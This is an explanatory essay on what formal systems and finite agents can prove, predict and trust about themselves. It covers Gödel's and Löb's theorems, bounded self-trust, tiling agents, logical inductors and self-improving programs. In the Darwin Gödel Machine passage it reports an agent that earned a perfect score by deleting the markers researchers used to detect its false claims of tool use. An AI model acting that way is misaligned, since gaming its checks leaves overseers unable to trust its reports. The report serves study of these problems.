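PA can prove a conditional version of the second theorem about itself. The proof uses three facts, which the logician Martin Löb isolated and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out. The arrow → means "if … then".

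- *Recording*: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- *Combining*: PA proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- *Inner recording*: PA proves □A → □□A.

Let Con stand for ¬□(0 = 1), the statement that PA is consistent.

1. PA proves G → ¬□G, by the construction of G.
2. By recording and combining, PA proves □G → □¬□G.
3. By inner recording, PA proves □G → □□G.
4. So PA proves that if G has a proof, then □G and ¬□G both have proofs. Anything follows from a contradiction, so PA proves □G → □(0 = 1).
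5. Turned around, this is Con → ¬□G. Since ¬□G is equivalent to G, PA also proves Con → G.
6. By recording and combining, PA proves □Con → □G.
7. Steps 5 and 6 together give Con → ¬□Con.

PA therefore proves that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The second theorem follows, because if PA proved Con, it would prove both □Con (by recording) and ¬□Con (by step 7), and so would be inconsistent. Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel’s theorems*, describes the formal derivation of Con → G as the essential part of the proof.

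PA can prove that G is unprovable in PA only by assuming that PA is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every statement, and PA can prove this about itself. So if PA proved that even one statement had no proof in PA, it would also prove that PA is consistent. A consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, so it never proves that a statement has no proof in PA, even when the statement is 0 = 1. If we add to PA the axiom that PA is consistent, the resulting stronger system proves outright that PA doesn't prove G, but it can't prove its own consistency.

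### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether the opposite kind of sentence, one that is true exactly when PA proves it, is true or false. Löb answered with a more general theorem. He proved that if PA proves □A → A, then PA proves A. Henkin's sentence meets this condition, so PA proves it and it is true.

To derive the theorem, suppose PA proves □A → A. Gödel's method of constructing G also gives a sentence B such that PA proves B ↔ (□B → A).

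1. By recording and combining, PA proves □B → □(□B → A).
2. By combining again, PA proves □B → (□□B → □A).
3. By inner recording, PA proves □B → □□B.
4. So PA proves □B → □A. With the assumption that □A → A, this gives □B → A.
5. But □B → A is equivalent to B, so PA proves B.
6. By recording, PA proves □B, and step 4 then gives A.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates Löb's theorem with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If PA could prove the seemingly harmless statement "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it would also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

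Suppose a system proves "if this system proves A, then A" for every sentence A. This would be complete *self-trust*. When A is 0 = 1, Löb's theorem implies that the system proves 0 = 1, and from that it can prove everything. We can still add to PA the principle that whatever PA proves is true, but that principle doesn't cover the enlarged system's new theorems. The same obstacle arises when an agent has to decide whether to trust a successor that reasons as it does.

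### Does knowledge of limits have to come from outside?

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) draws a much stronger conclusion from self-reference. The preprint claims to prove that no finite system, whether a neural network or a legal code, can derive the proposition that describes its own intrinsic limits. Buono concludes that if an AI system mentions its limits, people must have supplied the idea. In Buono's view, the system could understand the theorem if someone explained it, but could not come up with it on its own.

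PA can represent its own proofs without containing a smaller copy of itself. It does this with a single formula, abbreviated □, and uses that formula to derive a proposition about its own limits in seven steps. This is a counterexample to one part of the argument, that a system which proved facts about its own limits would have to contain a representation of itself. That representation would supposedly have to contain another, and so on forever, which is impossible in a finite system.

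Buono counts the standard set theory, ZFC, as a finite system even though it has infinitely many axioms. PA also has infinitely many, because it has a separate induction axiom for each property, but this doesn't rule it out as a finite system in Buono's sense. The seven steps also work in von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory, which has finitely many axioms.

Suppose a system has two rules for addition. One replaces 0 + x with x, and the other replaces (x + 1) + y with (x + y) + 1. If a and b are new symbols, neither rule applies to a + b, so the expression is frozen. Buono also claims that no system can derive the fact that it has frozen expressions, because each rule changes one expression at a time and none operates on the whole list of rules.

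This is true of the two addition rules, which can't express any statement about rules. But Buono's theorem is supposed to cover systems that can code their own rules as numbers. Such a system can treat its list of rules as ordinary data, compare an expression with each rule in turn, and prove that none applies, because this is a finite calculation. So these systems can prove the proposition that Buono offers as an example of an unprovable limit.

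A weaker reading of the claim is true, but it is just Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: every consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some truth about itself unproved, such as its consistency. Buono accepts that the result concerns "at least one theorem" and that systems can prove many other facts about themselves. It doesn't follow that knowledge of a system's limits must come from outside it. A program that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA) needs no input, and it will eventually print Con → ¬□Con, which means that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

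In an appendix on language models, Buono concedes that a model may be too weak for the theorem to apply, and that people would share the limit. He therefore turns to a model combined with a proof checker such as Lean. The weaker reading then implies that, if Lean's logic is consistent, no language model, however large, can write a proof of that consistency that Lean will accept. But a model can print sentences it hasn't proved, so it can still describe this limit correctly.

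### Agents with a fixed limit

Real agents can't write proofs of unlimited length. Some people in online discussions of AI safety therefore argue that the paradoxes come from modelling agents as Turing machines. A Turing machine that halts uses a finite amount of time and memory, but that amount isn't fixed in advance, so neither of two such agents can put a limit on what the other may compute. They say that starting with agents that have strictly finite resources would avoid the paradoxes and let us treat the unlimited case as what happens when those resources grow.

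Questions about halting and consistency can be settled when they are restricted to finite cases. A closed machine with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop, so a larger machine can determine whether it halts. For consistency, let Con(n) mean that no proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic (PA) has n symbols or fewer. If PA is consistent, it can prove Con(n) for any particular n by checking every text of up to n symbols. But with 50 different symbols and n = 100, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts to check.

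Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) explains how PA can do much better. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. PA can't define truth for all its formulas at once, but it can define truth for formulas up to any given complexity. It can then prove that the axioms up to that complexity are true and that the rules preserve truth. Since 0 = 1 is false, no proof of n symbols can derive it. The length of this argument is polynomial in n.

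There is also a lower bound, which Harvey Friedman proved in 1979. The proof adapts Gödel's sentence to read "this sentence has no proof of n symbols or fewer". The adapted sentence is true and PA can prove it, but only with more than n symbols. Since this sentence has a short derivation from Con(n), the proof of Con(n) can't be very short either.

| System that proves Con(n) for PA | Length of the shortest proof |
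|---|---|
| PA itself | At least n^ε for some ε above 0, and at most polynomial in n |
| A system that proves PA's full consistency | About proportional to the number of digits in n |
| A much weaker system than PA | More than polynomial in n, if a conjecture of Pudlák's is right |

The proofs in the second row are short because the system has already proved Con(n) for every n and only has to fill in the number. If PA could prove its full consistency, its proofs of Con(n) would be just as short, which would contradict Friedman's bound. Pudlák notes that this is a new, if roundabout, proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

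A proof of Con(n) in PA wouldn't reassure someone who doubted PA, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. A proof in a weaker system that the doubter accepted would be more useful. Pudlák conjectured that for every system there is a stronger one whose bounded consistency the original can't prove with proofs of polynomial length. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) describes a more specific version, in which the stronger system is the original plus the axiom that the original is consistent. Adding an axiom the original can't prove isn't always enough, since Pavel Hrubeš found that some systems still have polynomial-length proofs of the enlarged system's bounded consistency. Proving Pudlák's conjecture would also show that P and NP differ, so it is likely to be very difficult.

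*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes an imaginary doubter called Ulphia, who thinks that only statements about numbers of feasible size have meaning. She asks whether PA has a contradiction short enough for anyone to write down, rather than whether PA is consistent. If conjectures like Pudlák's are right, any proof we can show her in a weak system will exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof. For example, if it took 2^√n symbols to exclude contradictions of up to n symbols, the proof for n = 10,000 would need about 10³⁰ symbols. Even with that proof, Ulphia could reasonably keep looking for a contradiction of 10,001 symbols.

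### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

A limit on proof length also makes some self-trust possible. For any specific statement A and limit k, PA can prove "if A has a proof of at most k symbols, then A". The proof is a finite check of every text of up to k symbols. If one of them proves A, then A follows, and if none does, the conditional is true because its "if" part is false.

Critch shows that the difficulty returns if we want a general rule for every limit. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be the maximum proof length we consider. Suppose PA proves that for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. If f(k) grows fast enough, PA then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Growth faster than the logarithm of k is enough if proofs are coded efficiently. For example, suppose p(k) is the statement 0 = 1 for every k. PA can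 prove the rule for each value of k separately, but if it proved the rule for all k at once, it would also prove 0 = 1.

This has a surprising consequence for programs that read each other's code. Suppose two such programs play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

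FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself when the limit k on its proof search is large enough. This may be surprising, because each program seems to be waiting for the other, so we might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. To see why the programs cooperate, let p(k) be the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy when the limit is k". By the design of FairBot, if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. PA can prove this for every k, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p(k) is true whenever k is large enough.

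FairBot always stops, so the result doesn't depend on giving agents unlimited time or proofs of unlimited length. The programs also don't have to be identical, as long as each cooperates when it finds a suitable proof that the other will. However, the proof shows only that some threshold for k exists, and a FairBot that tried every text would need time exponential in k. Contrary to the online argument, these theorems still matter when resources are strictly finite, because a designer who wants a method that works for every limit has to deal with Löb's theorem.

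### Lucas, Penrose and Gödel's disjunction

PA can't prove G, but people seem able to see that it is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes people more than machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose took up his case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Suppose a machine has the same mathematical abilities as some person.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do enough arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove.
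3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something the machine can't, and their abilities are not the same after all.

If the Lucas-Penrose argument is right, nobody can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* explains. That would include biological machines as well as electronic ones. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference Lemma*, most philosophers want to resist this conclusion but don't agree on which part of the argument to reject.

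The standard reply is that step 3 is too strong. Gödel's reasoning shows that the sentence is true *if* the machine is consistent. PA can prove the same conditional about itself, as step 5 of its derivation showed. The person has an advantage only if they also know the machine is consistent. Many people think they know this about PA because its axioms seem obviously true. But ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so a machine that uses ZFC has the same advantage over PA. To have an advantage over a machine that matches *all* of their mathematical abilities, the person would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent.

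People are not in a good position to know this. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on a few logical principles that seemed sound to him, until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, like the occasional faults of a machine, and that people correct the ones they notice. But a machine can also revise its axioms when it finds a contradiction, and being willing to correct mistakes doesn't show that none remain. The person also might not know which program the matching machine runs, and then they couldn't write down its Gödel sentence.

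Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind can prove more than any machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. Suppose that people, reasoning ideally, prove only truths. If some machine proves exactly the same statements, then it is consistent but can't prove that it is, so people can't prove it either. If there is no such machine, the mind can prove more than any machine. Lucas and Penrose claim to know that the second case holds, but Gödel's argument doesn't determine which one does.

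The disjunction is about ideal mathematicians who have unlimited time and paper. A real person proves only a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and a machine could store all of them in a list.

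## Can a finite agent predict, trust and improve itself?

Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what a reasoner can prove about itself. An agent also acts, and its next action may depend on what it has concluded about itself.

### Forecasts that the agent can read

Suppose a robot has to press a left or a right button at noon. Just before noon, a program displays a forecast of which button the robot will press. The robot's only rule is to read the forecast and press the other button. Whatever the program displays is therefore wrong, even if it has every fact about the robot, including the rule, and runs on a hypercomputer. In Turing's halting argument, program D makes program H wrong in the same way.

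A forecast of what the robot will do can still be correct if it is sealed in an envelope, because the robot can't react to it. But forecasts can't always be correct if the robot can always read them in time to react.

Limiting the robot's computing time doesn't solve the forecaster's problem. Suppose the robot has T steps of computing time before noon. A forecaster that takes longer than T steps can be right, because it can simulate everything the robot does, but its forecast comes too late for the robot to use. If the forecast is ready with a few steps to spare, the robot has time to do the opposite. A correct forecast therefore always takes more time than the robot has.

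In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved a general version that doesn't assume the forecaster is a computer. His *inference device* is anything that has a set-up, including the question it is asked, and gives a yes-or-no conclusion. It can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" No device can infer the opposite of its own conclusion, because it would have to conclude "yes" exactly when it concludes "no".

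Two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions either, if every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other. If the first is set up to answer "Is the other's conclusion yes?" and the second to answer "Is the other's conclusion no?", they can't both be right, because their conclusions would have to both match and differ. This is the game of matching pennies again, and the proof doesn't depend on computing power. But Wolpert's theorems rule out only guaranteed inference of everything, so a device may still be right about almost everything it is used for.

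### Can an agent compute how far ahead it can predict?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's limits with those of chaotic systems, such as the weather. If errors grow exponentially at rate λ, a prediction stays within a tolerance δ for at most

```
T(ε) = (1/λ) × ln( δ / (C × ε) )
```

where ε is the error in the first measurement and C is a constant. For the earlier weather example, in which an error of 0.1 degrees doubles every day (λ = ln 2, C = 1), the formula gives the same horizon of five days.

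Ganguly claims that no consistent reasoner can compute, for arbitrary chaotic environments, how far ahead its own predictor stays accurate. According to the proof sketch, the reasoner would have to simulate the environment indefinitely, which "relates to the halting problem".

Ganguly's sketch doesn't hold, because a proof would have to show that anyone who could compute these horizons could also solve the halting problem. Ganguly shows only that one way of looking for the horizon might never finish. Even that is doubtful, because the error in a chaotic system must eventually exceed the tolerance, so a program that can check the predictor's accuracy one day at a time will reach the day when the predictor fails. Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's second theorem, but a system that can't prove its own consistency may still be able to prove how accurate its predictor is.

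A different construction proves something close to the claim. For any program p, we can build an environment with infinitely many starting states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The weather is chaotic as before, except that from state n the temperature jumps by 100 degrees on the first day if p halts within n steps. Consider a predictor that ignores these jumps. If p never halts, its horizon is five days. If p halts, the predictor fails on the first day from some starting states, so no horizon covers them all. A program that could compute the horizon in every such environment would therefore solve the halting problem. This result depends on an environment built around an arbitrary program, so it gives no reason to think that weather forecasters can't find their own horizon. They can estimate it by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

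### Approving a better chess player

An agent that builds a more capable successor has to judge it without knowing what it will do. *Vinge's principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, is that where perfect play isn't feasible, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* illustrates this with Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict each of its moves could play chess at least as well by making those moves.

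Deep Blue's programmers decided to run it without knowing exactly which moves it would make. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* explains that they knew how it searched through possible games, and this justified an abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively. As people grow more confident in a chess program's strength, they become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move.

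A reader of the Arbital page correctly objected that people could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second. At that speed, someone who took a minute over each position would need about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its search. Vinge's principle is therefore about limited resources. With an arbitrarily large finite computer, the programmers could have run the program in advance against every possible line of play.

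### Trust that runs out

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A later research proposal, *seeking collaborators*, describes the broader problem as determining when one intelligence can trust another.

Löb's theorem creates an obstacle for agents that require proof before they act. Suppose a parent agent acts only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the action serves its goal, and it is deciding whether to build a child agent that follows the same rule.

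1. The parent can't list the child's future acts, so it needs a general proof that all of them will serve the goal.
2. It can prove that the child will act only when PA proves that the act serves the goal.
3. To conclude that the act really does serve the goal, the parent needs the principle that such proofs in PA are reliable.
4. By Löb's theorem, if PA could prove this principle for a statement, it could already prove the statement itself. It would therefore have to prove in advance that every act the child might consider serves the goal, including harmful ones.

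The parent therefore can't approve a child that reasons exactly as it does, but it can approve one that accepts fewer proofs. Let PA₁ be PA plus the principle that whatever PA proves is true, let PA₂ add the same principle about PA₁, and so on. A parent that uses PA₁₀₀ can approve a child that uses PA₉₉, and that child can approve one that uses PA₉₈. Each generation accepts fewer proofs than the one before, even if it runs on faster hardware. The hundredth descendant uses plain PA and can't approve a successor at all.

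Unrestricted trust causes a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants a button to get pressed eventually, and may leave this to tomorrow's version of itself if it can prove that the button will get pressed. If the agent can prove this every day, it will wait every day, and the button will never get pressed.

Critics replied that real agents won't insist on mathematical proof. They are probably right, but we still need to explain when trust is justified without it. Probabilities might provide an answer.

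### Knowing one's own probabilities

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a *reflection principle* for a reasoner that assigns a probability P to every statement, including statements about P:

```
if a < P(φ) < b, then P( "a < P(φ) < b" ) = 1
```

The reasoner is certain of its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but never knows them exactly. This slight uncertainty prevents a paradox. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own probability is below 0.8. If its probability were 0.7, the reasoner would be certain that it was below 0.8 and therefore that the statement was true, so the probability would have to be 1. If the probability were 0.9, the same reasoning would require it to be 0. The only consistent value is 0.8, because the reasoner then can't rule out that the true value is slightly lower.

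Christiano and his co-authors proved that some assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle and is consistent with logic. But no program can compute such an assignment, however large the computer, so they had not yet described a reasoner that anyone could build.

### A market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them day by day. A slow theorem prover runs in the background and releases new theorems. The aim is to give sensible probabilities to statements the prover hasn't reached yet.

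The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market for what Aaronson, in *Stuff That's Happened*, calls "mathematical truth futures". A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. A *trader* is a polynomial-time program that buys and sells shares each day at the current prices. It *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader exploits it.

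Suppose the market price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stays at 30 cents as n grows. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader that sells one share in each statement gains 20 cents a share on average, or about $200 over a thousand digits. The price has to approach 10 cents to prevent such profits, unless some fast method can predict the digits.

To find suitable prices, the algorithm goes through a list of all possible traders, adding one each day. It limits how much each can lose, gives later traders less weight and combines their orders into one. Because each trader's orders must change smoothly with the prices, there are always prices on day n at which the combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The total gain over all days is therefore at most a dollar.

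Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner that isn't logically omniscient. They designed logical inductors for only two of these, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow. For example, if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, a logical inductor based on PA learns to expect no contradiction in PA from proofs of up to f(n) symbols, for any computable function f. But it never becomes certain that PA has no contradictions at all, because PA can neither prove nor disprove this.

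### What the market expects of itself

A logical inductor can also price statements about its own prices, such as "the price of this statement on day n is below 80 cents". If the price were 50 cents, the statement would be true and traders would buy, while at 90 cents it would be false and they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that as n grows, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no trader can tell in time whether it will be above or below. The problem resembles forecasting the contrary robot, except that a probability can converge even when no definite answer is stable.

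The inductor's beliefs about its later beliefs satisfy two further theorems. Today's price approaches the price the inductor expects on a chosen later day. If it knew that it would price a statement at 90 cents next month, it would already price it near 90 cents. The other theorem is about self-trust:

```
probability now of φ, given that its later probability will exceed p  ≳  p
```

Here ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". If the inductor learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it should now give it a probability of at least about 90 per cent. This form of self-trust replaces "if I prove φ, then φ is true", which Löb's theorem rules out.

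In the exact theorem, the inductor gets only a slightly imprecise value for its later price, because knowing the exact price could make trust a mistake. Suppose the statement is "my later price for this statement will be below 50 cents". If the inductor learned that the later price would be exactly 60 cents, it would know the statement was false and should not trust its later self's price.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, over endless sequences of statements. They don't specify how accurate the inductor's probability for any single statement will be on a given day, or when the errors will become small. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't direct more computation to the questions that merit it. It searches by brute force for prices that work under every combination of true and false, and each extra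 statement doubles the number of combinations.

A better algorithm could reduce this computing time, but not to polynomial time. If the prices took only polynomial time to compute, a trader could calculate the price of the 80-cent statement in advance and would know whether the statement was true. The trader could then buy a share worth a dollar for less than 80 cents if it was true, or sell a worthless share for at least 80 cents if it was false. By waiting for each bet to pay out before making the next, the trader could keep winning forever. So the market has to use more computing time than any of its traders, just as the forecaster needed more time than the robot.

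MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, fixes a limit on computing time and looks for the method of betting that scores best within it. MacFie compares methods on whole families of questions, because the best method for a single question is to print the right answer. The account covers only questions that some program can settle, since a bet on a statement with no proof or disproof never pays out.

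### Improvement by proof and by trial

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine* in 2003. It starts with a program for solving problems, a description of its own code and hardware, and a measure of expected success. While the program runs, another part of the machine searches for proofs. The machine rewrites its code, including the proof searcher, only after proving that the change will do better than keeping the current code and searching further. If its axioms are true, every rewrite is an improvement by its own measure, but it may never find a proof that justifies one.

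The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI described in 2025, replaced proofs with tests. It kept an archive of coding agents that used the same fixed language model but had different tools and instructions. In each round, it chose an agent, usually one with a high score or few descendants, to edit its own code. The modified agent joined the archive if it still worked. Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

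The agents improved without proofs, but an improvement meant a higher score on the benchmarks. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded agents for no longer falsely claiming to have used their tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims.

### Can a program judge every proposed change?

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on any automatic *gate*, a program that approves or rejects changes to another program. They score a program 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. No gate can approve every change that raises this score, reject all others, and always stop.

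1. Start with an agent that stops and prints 0, so its score is 0.
2. Propose a replacement that runs the gate on this very proposal. It prints 0 if the gate approves and 1 if the gate rejects.
3. If the gate approves, the replacement scores 0, so the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement.
4. If the gate rejects, the replacement scores 1, so the gate has missed an improvement.

The replacement works like the contrary robot. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. The bad proposal still exists if the gate's code is hidden, though an attacker may not be able to find it.

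The theorem assumes that proposals can be any programs and may run for any length of time, and that the gate must never approve a bad change or miss a good one. A gate can easily avoid just one of these mistakes, by rejecting everything or by approving everything. A Gödel machine with true axioms makes no bad changes, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

Moser and colleagues exclude gates that consult a person, because such a gate isn't a computable procedure in their model. But this exemption fails if people always give an answer and their judgments follow computable laws, because the person and the gate together are then equivalent to some program, and the theorem applies to that program.

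Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also conclude that improvement is undecidable in general. They construct programs that can simulate and modify themselves, and claim that these are equivalent to Gödel machines in a certain sense. The construction assumes that a program has an adequate description of itself. They doubt that current language models have one, but they base this doubt on how the models are built, not on the theorem.

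### What a time limit leaves out

The question becomes decidable if the gate tests a fixed number of proposals and stops each test after T steps, because it can then run every test and compare the results. The contrary replacement no longer works because it has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so the replacement times out and scores 0. But the gate now measures only what programs do within T steps, which is a proxy for what their designers want.

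Moser and colleagues show that the proxy can mislead even without an adversary. Suppose an agent can solve all 20 of its tasks, but none within the time limit. Each update makes it faster at one task and unable to solve another.

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved in all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

Every update passes the gate, although each one reduces what the agent can do. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

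Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, asks when an agent that learns from a teacher can be certain it no longer needs one. Suppose the teacher picks some of the last three binary digit positions and labels each whole number 1 if its digits in those positions have an odd sum, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows this, but not which positions the teacher picked. It asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules still fit, one using the last two digits and one using only the third from last, and they disagree about the number 1. If the learner had asked about 1 instead of 6, it would have found the rule and could have classified every number correctly without the teacher.

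This guarantee assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes and that the learner knows what form the rule takes. Lu proves that when candidate rules are written as programs, no single program can find enough questions to separate the rules in every finite list. Two programs may agree on every number tried so far because they are equivalent, or because they first differ at a much larger number. A halting oracle could find the questions.

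A learner that accepts a small risk of error can often stop sooner. In one of Lu's experiments, inputs that could reveal the whole rule were rare. Learners that aimed for an error rate of at most 2 per cent dismissed the teacher in about 91 per cent of trials, compared with about 5 per cent for learners that waited until the inputs they happened to receive determined the rule. Learners that knew which questions to ask always learned the exact rule.

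## How do finite agents judge their own abilities and decide when to stop thinking?

Someone choosing between two flats can spend another hour comparing them or sign for one now. Working out whether the hour is worth spending also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work that out. Suppose the comparison takes an hour, deciding whether to make it takes half an hour, deciding whether to spend that half hour takes a quarter of an hour, and so on. The total is then two hours. But if every step takes an hour, the total is infinite.

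The economist John Conlisk described this regress in 1996 as an obstacle for theories in which people take the effort of thinking into account. Barton Lipman had shown in 1991 that, under certain conditions, economists can treat the endless series as a single problem, in which a person chooses optimally given an imperfect view of the options. This makes the theory consistent, but the person with two flats still has to follow a rule at some level without asking whether it is the best one.

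### The value of a computation

In the late 1980s, Eric Horvitz, and Stuart Russell with Eric Wefald, proposed treating a computation like any other action that has benefits and costs:

```
value of a computation = expected value of the choice made after it
                         − expected value of the best choice now
                         − cost of the computation
```

Suppose the first flat is worth 10 to you and your best guess for the second is 8. An hour's research has a 20 per cent chance of showing that the second is worth 15, and an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is worth 6.25. You would switch only in the first case, gaining 5, so the research is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 before you subtract the value of the hour. If the research could never show that the second flat was worth more than 9.5, it would be worth nothing, however much it improved your estimate, because you would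 take the first flat anyway.

In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, Horvitz (1987) discusses medical software. A complete analysis may recommend the best treatment, but a doctor also has to consider the harm the delay could cause. A rough method that answers sooner can therefore have a higher expected value, even for someone who regards probability theory as the only correct way to reason.

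Calculating the 20 per cent in the example also takes computation. Russell and Wefald limited this extra work by estimating the value of only one further step at a time. *Sampling with Costs* (2015) gives a similar rule for shoppers, who should try on another pair of jeans if the expected improvement over the best pair so far outweighs the effort of trying it on. Looking one step ahead takes little computation, but it can make an agent stop too early when one more step would not help but two would.

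### How many samples are enough?

People often seem to decide by drawing only one or a few samples from their beliefs, as if they imagined a few possible outcomes and went with the majority. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue that this may be the best policy in the long run, because quick decisions leave time for more of them.

Suppose a person's evidence makes option A right with probability 0.7 and option B right with probability 0.3. She can't access these probabilities directly, but she can imagine outcomes, or samples, and 70 per cent of them favour A. If she takes one sample and chooses the option it favours, she is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. More samples make her more likely to choose A, but she can never be right more than 70 per cent of the time, because A is right only that often. The last two columns assume that a correct choice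 earns 100 points.

| Samples | Chance of choosing A | Chance of being right | Net points at 1 per sample | Net points at 2 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (toss a coin) | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 70% | 58.0% | 57.0 | 56.0 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 61.4% | 58.4 | 55.4 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 63.5% | 58.5 | 53.5 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 58.0 | 51.0 |

If she loses 1 point per sample, she should stop after five samples, and if she loses 2 points, she should stop after one. If she would lose more than 8 points per sample, she should toss a coin.

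The table leaves out even numbers of samples because each is no more accurate than the odd number before it. A second sample either agrees with the first or produces a tie, which she breaks by flipping a coin, so her accuracy stays at 58 per cent. An agent that looked only one sample ahead would therefore stop after one, even if samples took almost no time.

Sampling more may also take time from other decisions. If a sample takes one second and acting on a decision takes ten, she makes about 190 correct decisions an hour with one sample each, but only 152 with five. If acting takes a minute, five samples are slightly better, with 35.2 correct decisions an hour compared with 34.2.

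The regress returns because the best number of samples depends on the probability, which she can't observe directly. Suppose she loses 2 points for each sample and faces three kinds of decision equally often, in which the better option is right with probability 0.55, 0.7 or 0.9.

| Rule | Points at 0.55 | Points at 0.7 | Points at 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always toss a coin | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
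| Always take one sample | 48.5 | 56.0 | 80.0 | 61.5 |
| Always take three samples | 44.7 | 55.4 | 81.8 | 60.6 |
| Best number each time | 50.0 | 56.0 | 81.8 | 62.6 |

Choosing the best number of samples each time would earn her 1.1 points more than always taking one. If working out that number loses her more than 1.1 points, she does better with the fixed rule.

### Judging programs instead of decisions

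Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose judging an agent's whole program instead of its individual decisions. They distinguish four standards of rationality:

- *Perfect rationality*: at every moment, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value, given its information. No real agent can do this in a complicated world, because thinking takes time.
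- *Calculative rationality*: the agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- *Metalevel rationality*: for each decision, the agent chooses the best combination of thinking and acting, allowing for the cost of the thinking. The regress arises here, because choosing the combination also takes time.
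- *Bounded optimality*: the agent's program does at least as well, in the environments it will face, as any other program that could run on the same machine.

For a given machine M and set of environments E, the last standard is

```
best program = argmax V(l, M, E),  over every program l that runs on M
```

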